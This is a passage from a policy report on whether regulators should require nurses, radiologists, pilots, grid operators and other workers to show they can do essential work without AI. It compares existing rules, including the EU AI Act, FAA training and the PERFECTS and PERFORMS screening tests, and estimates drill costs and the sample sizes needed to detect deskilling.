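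If an organisation puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the rules generally apply only after a significant change in its design. For example, a bank that introduces a credit-scoring system in November 2027 would have no duty under Article 26 to assign competent overseers until it significantly changes the system's design. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

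The amended Act also narrows what counts as a safety component, a category that affects which AI systems are high-risk. A tool used only to assist users or improve performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That could exclude some tools that people gradually come to depend on. For example, an AI adviser at a power plant might seem harmless while experienced staff can work without it, but become much more important once they lose that ability.

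The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 26. The Commission could use them to recommend regular work without AI or to explain how organisations might test an overseer's judgement, but the guidelines could not create a binding examination by themselves. Article 26 leaves duties under other national and EU laws in place, so laws for particular professions can still impose stricter ones.

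### AI rules in other countries

South Korea has taken a similar approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 according to the World Economic Forum, makes organisations that provide high-impact AI responsible for safety, transparency, and human management and supervision. It does not require people to be tested regularly on doing the work without AI. The Forum notes that Australia, by contrast, has so far declined to pass a separate AI law for private companies.

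Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is narrower but has more specific requirements for training and backup. It applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions. Departments rate each system from level I to IV according to its likely effects. At the two highest levels, they must have a contingency plan or backup system in case the automated system is unavailable. At level IV, employees must also receive recurrent training, and the department must be able to verify that they completed it.

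The Canadian government's directive is closer to what a benefits agency would need than a general duty to employ competent people. But completing a course does not prove that someone can decide a claim, and the backup may be another computer. The government could strengthen the directive by requiring departments to process a sample of claims without the automated system and measure the errors and delays.

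### Who could require a test without AI?

The table compares the rules and shows the most direct way to add a test done without AI. Here, "automation off" includes losing an important automatic aid while other equipment keeps working.

| Work | What people or organisations must do | How often | Who examines it | Automation off? | How to require a test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators | Pass an operating test | Yearly | Plant owner under an NRC-approved programme, or the NRC | Yes, in the standard training tasks | NRC rule or order |
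| North American grid operators | Hold a certificate, train and join drills | Certificate every 3 years; restoration training yearly | NERC examines first-time candidates; employers and coordinators run training and drills | Partly, in restoration drills | New NERC standard, which FERC can order |
| Ships' navigating officers | Show that they can navigate without satellites | At first certification; renewal usually relies on sea service | National authorities | Yes, at first certification | IMO amendment or stricter national rule |
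| US air traffic controllers and traffic managers | Qualify for their work and take recurrent training | Depends on the training | FAA | Partly, in procedures without radar | FAA order |
| People who read Pap smears in the US | Pass a slide test | Yearly | A CMS-approved testing programme | No explicit rule on AI | CMS regulation |
| Doctors who read mammograms in the US | Read at least 960 mammograms | Every 2 years | FDA-supervised inspectors check records | No | FDA regulation |
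| US hospitals | Hold emergency exercises | Twice a year | Hospital, subject to inspection | Only if the scenario includes it | CMS regulation |
| EU and UK banks | Test systems and continuity of services | At least yearly in the EU; regularly in the UK | Bank, subject to supervision | Only if the scenario includes it | Supervisors can press for drills; individual tests need new rules |
| Organisations using high-risk AI in the EU | Assign competent overseers | No test interval | No required examiner | No | New EU or national law, or a rule for the sector |
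| Most office workers, including programmers | Usually no legal test of competence | None | None | No | New law or an employer's own rule |

The NRC, FAA, CMS and FDA could use their existing powers to add tests that the people they regulate must take without AI. FERC and the IMO could do so through the bodies and procedures that set standards for grid operators and ships' officers. All six would still have to choose a suitable test, follow their usual procedures and, in some cases, justify the cost. Nuclear operators are the best group to start with because they already have a yearly test, approved simulators and tasks that involve failed automation.

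CMS could also use its existing powers to specify the loss of AI in a hospital exercise, and financial supervisors could use theirs to ask a bank to demonstrate an essential service without its models. Requiring every individual doctor or bank employee to pass a test without AI would generally take new professional rules or legislation.

Usually no regulator checks the competence of individual fraud analysts, benefits caseworkers or programmers, though governments can set standards for their own caseworkers. A programmer at an ordinary company often has neither a professional examiner nor a service regulator, so a public testing requirement would mean creating one. Employers could introduce their own tests much sooner.

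## What a requirement across sectors would have to specify, and what it would cost

A law that required only that organisations be able to work without AI would let each of them decide what that meant. Whoever writes the rule must specify which work it covers, who takes the test, how much of the work they must keep running and for how long, whether they know the date in advance, what counts as a pass, and what happens after a failure. Each choice also creates a way to comply without being able to do the work.

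### Which work, and how much of it

The rule makes most sense for work that cannot wait and that people could still do in some form without AI, such as reading emergency brain scans. A rule that covers a service, such as a duty to read those scans within an hour, is harder to avoid than one that covers a type of software. If the rule applied to AI that "makes decisions", a hospital could escape it by describing its scan-sorting tool as advisory, even if nobody there had sorted the queue by hand for years.

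The requirement should allow a department to do less work than normal, since one that could manage its normal output without AI would have little need for it. Air traffic controllers handle fewer flights when they lose radar, and a hospital could likewise postpone routine scans. The regulator would then need to set minimums for both volume and accuracy, because staff could meet a volume target alone by rushing, or an accuracy target alone by doing very little. Organisations will tend to propose low minimums, so the regulator could base the one for volume on the number of urgent cases on a busy day rather than an average one.

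An exercise for a whole department tests staffing as well as skill. Managers could put their best staff on duty for it, but that would be harder if the examiner picked a shift at random from the roster. Doctors who cover a hospital alone at night need individual tests too.

### How long the test should last

A pilot whose automation fails has to keep control until the aircraft reaches a runway, which usually takes hours at most. After the ransomware attack on Ascension, hospital staff worked on paper for weeks. The proposed 72-hour test lies between these cases, but no data support that length.

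No hospital could reasonably switch off its AI for weeks as an exercise, but a short drill can show how fast work piles up. Suppose a department completes 80 percent of its normal work without AI. After one day it is a fifth of a day's work behind, and after three weeks it is more than four days' work behind. Managers can use the rate from a one-day drill to estimate when the delays would begin to harm routine patients. They would learn little about exhaustion or who would cover for staff on leave, so they would need to plan for those separately.

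A department could make a one-day drill look easy by holding it on a quiet Sunday, or by clearing its queue beforehand and letting work accumulate afterwards. Examiners could catch this by comparing the queue that day with the queue in the weeks before and after.

### Announced and surprise tests

To accredit a hospital, outside surveyors check it against set standards, usually on dates the hospital knows in advance. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026) describes how hospitals have gamed these visits by putting the most compliant staff on duty, building friendly relations with surveyors, diverting surveyors' attention from weak areas and arranging the timetable to hide problems.

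Since July 2023, Australia has required its public and private hospitals to be assessed at short notice, which can mean 48 hours. It is not clear that this reveals more problems. Scanlan and colleagues cite a Danish trial in which unannounced surveys were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems. They found no research on how short notice affects a hospital's safety culture, and are now studying that at two hospitals in Queensland.

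The Danish result may not apply to AI-off drills, because surveyors look at many things that a hospital cannot change in a week, whereas a radiologist who knows the date can practise the night before. That preparation partly achieves the aim if the test is meant to make people practise, but it makes the test a poor measure of what they could do in a sudden failure. Airlines deal with this by recording First Look grades, which show how pilots perform before any practice.

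Surprise drills also carry risks. Hunter and colleagues, who propose reliance drills, suggest that a manager could secretly choose the time so that a drill does not coincide with an emergency. An authority could similarly announce a three-month window for an AI-off drill but not the day, and let the senior person on duty postpone it if patients would be in danger. The authority would have to count the postponements, or a hospital could put the drill off indefinitely.

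### Pass marks and penalties

A poorly chosen pass mark can teach people to do the wrong thing. The FAA's standard for testing how pilots respond to an approaching stall used to refer to "minimal loss of altitude." The most important response is to lower the nose, which usually means losing altitude, so a pilot who wanted a good grade had a reason to hesitate. The FAA warned that people might be misreading the phrase and later removed it. A hospital drill that rewarded speed alone could similarly encourage doctors to skip the difficult parts of a scan.

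England's lung cancer screening programme sets its standard in another way. Every radiologist who reads its scans must take a yearly test called PERFECTS, in which they interpret prepared cases. The organisers identify weak readers by how far their scores are from the average (Babar, Selby and colleagues, 2026, *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program*). Mild outliers may be monitored in the next round, while severe outliers may have to retake the test and discuss their performance with a responsible colleague.

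A mark set relative to the average would miss a loss of skill from AI dependence if every reader declined by the same amount, because the average would fall too. An authority would also need a fixed mark, preferably based on how people performed before they began using AI. It could repeat some cases every few years to measure change, but would have to keep them secret so that readers could not memorise the answers.

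Harsher penalties give people more reason both to prepare and to cheat. The graded response in PERFECTS is a sensible compromise for individuals. Organisations are harder to penalise, since closing an emergency department that failed a drill would hurt the patients the rule is meant to protect. A regulator could instead require a repeat drill within three months, publish the result and forbid further cuts to the staff who provide the fallback. Managers marking their own hospital's drill would be tempted to pass it, so at least one examiner should come from outside.

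### What the pilots' exercises cost

Airlines already had most of the simulators, instructors and training days they needed, an advantage most other employers would lack. When the FAA issued its 2013 training rule, more than 95 percent of the simulators it had evaluated for airline aircraft met the required level, although many still needed upgrades to reproduce stalls and upsets.

The FAA estimated that extended envelope training would add 30 to 45 minutes to recurrent training. The agency also estimated that simulator hire averages $500 an hour, so 45 minutes costs $375 before the instructor's fee and the pilots' wages. Pilots repeat most of the exercises every two years, which brings the hire cost to less than $200 a year.

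Airlines had criticized the cost estimates for the broader 2011 proposal, and several of their objections also apply to these figures. Seven airlines and the pilots' union ALPA said the FAA had underestimated how long the tasks would take. The FAA then timed two of its own pilots as they flew the new exercises in an Airbus A330 simulator in June 2012. They did not fly the full stall or the stick-pusher exercise, so the FAA substituted the time recorded for a similar task in an earlier trial. Both pilots were current on the aircraft, and an ordinary pilot who needed several attempts to meet the standard would take longer.

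Airlines also said they hire simulators in four-hour blocks, not by the hour, and that union agreements may limit how long pilots can train in a day. The FAA replied that airlines had five years to renegotiate their contracts and agreements. Others complained that the FAA had left out the capital cost of changing equipment and facilities, but the FAA said the hourly price already included it. The FAA also removed air fares, hotels and daily allowances from its estimate because it expected the new exercises to fit into existing training days.

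The FAA tested some of these assumptions. It estimated a ten-year cost of $323.1 million if simulator hire cost $550 an hour, and $332.4 million at $600. Each extra $50 an hour therefore adds about $9.3 million, which implies that hire at $500 an hour accounts for roughly $93 million of a total of about $314 million. Most of the cost must come from other things, such as pilots' and instructors' time. The estimated benefits of $689.2 million exceeded the costs even with an extra day of travel.

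Some buyers faced much higher prices. The aviation news outlet AIN (2013) reported that AOPA, a pilots' association, had objected to a related rule on pilot certificates. AOPA said the University of North Dakota had received an $8 million quote for a suitable simulator and would have to charge students $1,000 an hour, without counting the building or staff. At that price, the total cost of the airline rule would rise to about $407 million, still well below the estimated benefits.

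The four-hour blocks could matter more. If an airline had to buy a whole block for each 45-minute session and could not use the rest, it would pay $2,000 instead of $375. Applying that ratio to all the simulator hire would raise the total to about $717 million, slightly more than the estimated benefits. This is an extreme case, because airlines can fill the remaining time with other required training. But it shows how much the cost depends on fitting new exercises into existing sessions, which an office or hospital without them could not do.

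The burden was also uneven. The FAA found that complying would cost more than 1 percent of annual revenue at two of the 22 small airlines it examined. Small hospitals and banks could face the same problem, since planning a drill takes almost as much work for ten people as for a hundred.

### What a one-day drill might cost a hospital

No one appears to have published a cost estimate for an AI-off drill, so this example uses invented figures. Ten radiologists each work an eight-hour shift. With AI, they take 10 minutes per scan and read 480 scans in total. Without it, they take 12 minutes per scan and read 400. They read the urgent scans first, so 80 routine patients wait an extra day for their results.

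The AI keeps running during the drill, but the ten radiologists cannot see its output. An additional radiologist can see it and steps in if the AI flags something urgent that a colleague has missed. This protects patients and produces a list of disagreements to study afterwards.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, briefing and report | 40 hours at $100 | $4,000 |
| Safety radiologist | 8 hours at $250 | $2,000 |
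| Outside examiner | 8 hours at $150 | $1,200 |
| Overtime to read the 80 delayed scans | About 13 hours at $250 | $3,300 |
| Delay to patients | 80 patients, one day each, at $100 a day | $8,000 |
| Total | | $18,500 |

The drill costs $1,850 per radiologist, and patients bear more than 40% of that. A hospital that looked only at its own budget would put the total at $10,500.

The total depends most on how quickly the department catches up. If the delayed patients waited a week instead of a day, it would rise to $66,500. If scans took 15 minutes without AI instead of 12, but the department still cleared the backlog the next day, the total would be about $29,900. A hospital that cannot arrange overtime should therefore run a shorter drill or limit it to part of the department.

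Whether the drills are worth $18,500 a year depends on how often the AI fails and how much they help when it does. If a serious failure occurred once every five years, the drills would have to prevent $92,500 of harm per failure to break even. Preventing a single death or disability could justify that, but nobody has measured how much harm such drills prevent. The list of disagreements might also reveal errors in the AI, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

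### Why a doctor's results cannot serve as a yearly test

Monitoring doctors' ordinary results could not replace special tests of individuals, because it takes too many procedures to tell a real decline from chance. For example, a fall in detection from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, as in the Polish colonoscopy study, would be hard to confirm from one doctor's results.

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number needed in each of two periods:

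n = [a√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average. The value of a depends on how often the authority will accept a false alarm. At the usual 5 percent level, it is 1.960. The value of b depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real change of this size. For 80 percent power, it is 0.842. With rates of 0.284 and 0.224, the formula becomes:

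n = [1.960 × 0.6156 + 0.842 × 0.6141]² ÷ 0.06² ≈ 825

An endoscopist would therefore need about 825 unaided colonoscopies before starting to use AI and another 825 afterwards. Few do that many in a year. *Sustained success in endoscopic performance* (Keating, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) studied endoscopists in Ireland who had been active for five years in a row and grouped them by how many colonoscopies they did. The table applies the formula to each group's average.

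| Endoscopists in Ireland | Colonoscopies a year | Years to reach 825 | Chance of detecting the fall from one year before and one year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most active | 380 | 2.2 | 48% |
| Intermediate | 155 | 5.3 | 23% |
| Least active | 59 | 14 | 11% |

Even for the most active group, a yearly comparison would miss the fall about half the time. These figures assume that doctors do every colonoscopy without AI. If they used AI for half of the procedures, the number of years needed would double. Halving the size of the fall would roughly quadruple the number of procedures required to detect it.

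The problem is worse for rarer conditions. Lung screening finds cancer in only 1 to 1.5 percent of scans. Babar and colleagues say that judging a reader by the number of cancers found would take several years of data, and that patients could come to considerable harm in that time.

The HLH Imaging Group, which employs Babar and several co-authors, reads about 85 percent of the programme's scans. Every three months, HLH instead checks how often each reader refers patients for further review. Referrals are much more common than cancers, so the data accumulate faster, but the quarterly rates are still noisy. With 125 scans in a quarter, a reader whose true referral rate for lung nodules is 5 percent would exceed the programme's 7 percent limit by chance in about one quarter out of six. HLH therefore treats readers as outliers only if they exceed a limit in two consecutive quarters, which would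 happen to that reader by chance about 3 percent of the time.

Referral rates do not show whether the referrals were right. The method assumes that readers who are closer to the average make better decisions, and a reader could satisfy it by adjusting her referrals to match her colleagues'. To look for missed findings, HLH also has another radiologist read a random 5 percent of the scans reported as needing no action. Readers cannot prepare for this check because they do not know which scans the company will choose. HLH's readers work with AI, but a hospital could use the same check on scans that its doctors read without it.

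### Testing people on prepared cases

Grading one clinician every year therefore requires prepared cases with known answers. An organiser can include many more cancers than a doctor would normally see, and can give everyone the same cases so that differences between patients don't affect the comparison. The UK's PERFORMS scheme for breast screening already works this way. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) reports that the scheme is compulsory for all mammogram readers and issues sets of 60 cases twice a year. Because unnecessary recalls were increasing, the organisers also offered an optional set on features that do not need further investigation. Grading needs to count unnecessary recalls as well as missed cancers, because a reader who recalls every woman will miss no cancers.

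Scores on these cases are somewhat related to how readers perform in real work. Chen, James and colleagues (2020) found in *Relationship Between Mammography Readers Real-life Performance and Performance in a Test set* that readers flagged as outliers by PERFORMS detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 7.9 for other readers. The difference is real but modest, so a poor score justifies a closer look at a reader but is weak grounds for dismissal. Follow-up need not be expensive, because few people get very low scores. Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025) reported in *Breast imaging readers’ performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* that 2.7 percent of participants in an international trial of the test had extremely low cancer detection.

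A 60-case test is still imprecise. If half the cases contained cancer and a reader normally found 80 percent of those cancers, chance alone would typically shift her score by about 7 percentage points. Combining results from several rounds would reduce this error.

Testing radiologists on prepared cases may be cheaper than a drill. If each case took three minutes, a set would take a radiologist three hours, which would cost $750 at the rate assumed earlier. Patients would not wait longer if the hospital arranged cover. Preparing and checking new cases would cost more, but a national programme could spread that cost over hundreds of readers. The drill is still needed because prepared cases do not test staffing.

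### Who should set and enforce the rule

One authority could write and enforce a rule for every sector. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration inspects most kinds of private workplace and enforces a general duty to keep them free of recognised serious hazards. A similar agency for AI dependence could cover programmers and others whose competence no regulator now checks. But its inspectors would have to assess work in fields as different as radiology and payments. They would probably end up examining plans and training records, which are easy to compare across sectors but are weak evidence of ability.

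Another option is a common standard that each sector's own regulator enforces. The standard could require every covered organisation to name its essential services, set a minimum level for each, hold a yearly exercise with an outside examiner and keep the results. Health and financial regulators would set the figures for their sectors. ICAO's standards for pilots are a similar case, since each country applies them through its own authority. The EU AI Act also leaves enforcement of its oversight duties at banks mainly to financial supervisors. The weakness is uneven enforcement, because a regulator close to its industry may set an easy minimum.

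Public buyers can act without waiting for a new law on AI. To take part in Medicare, 17 types of healthcare provider and supplier must meet CMS's emergency-preparedness rules, which include exercises. NHS England requires lung-screening readers to take the PERFECTS test, including radiologists who work through HLH, a private company. It could add a round without AI to that test.

But a buyer can impose conditions only on suppliers that want its business, and it has less power over them when it has few alternatives. NHS England could hardly drop a company that reads 85 percent of its lung scans. Buyers can also relax conditions that providers find burdensome. In 2019 CMS cut the requirement for outpatient providers to one exercise a year as part of an effort to reduce regulation.

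Insurers have a direct interest in preventing losses, and Hunter and colleagues note that they typically charge less to organisations that manage risk well. One American health insurer's programme went further than checking paperwork. Actors posing as patients visited primary care practices in the programme without warning, to measure the quality of care and give the clinicians feedback (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020, *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*). Of 64 clinicians, 59 volunteered. This suggests that professionals will accept surprise tests meant to help them improve, but it doesn't show that they would accept tests that could get them fired. Insurers also have little reason to require drills against harm they don't have to pay for.

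For hospitals, banks and power companies, a common standard enforced by existing regulators looks best, because those regulators know the work and can already demand improvements. Public buyers could try out the drills sooner, find out what they cost, and cover some work that no regulator oversees. For example, a government department that depends on a software supplier could require in the contract that the supplier's programmers repair a serious fault without their AI assistant once a year.
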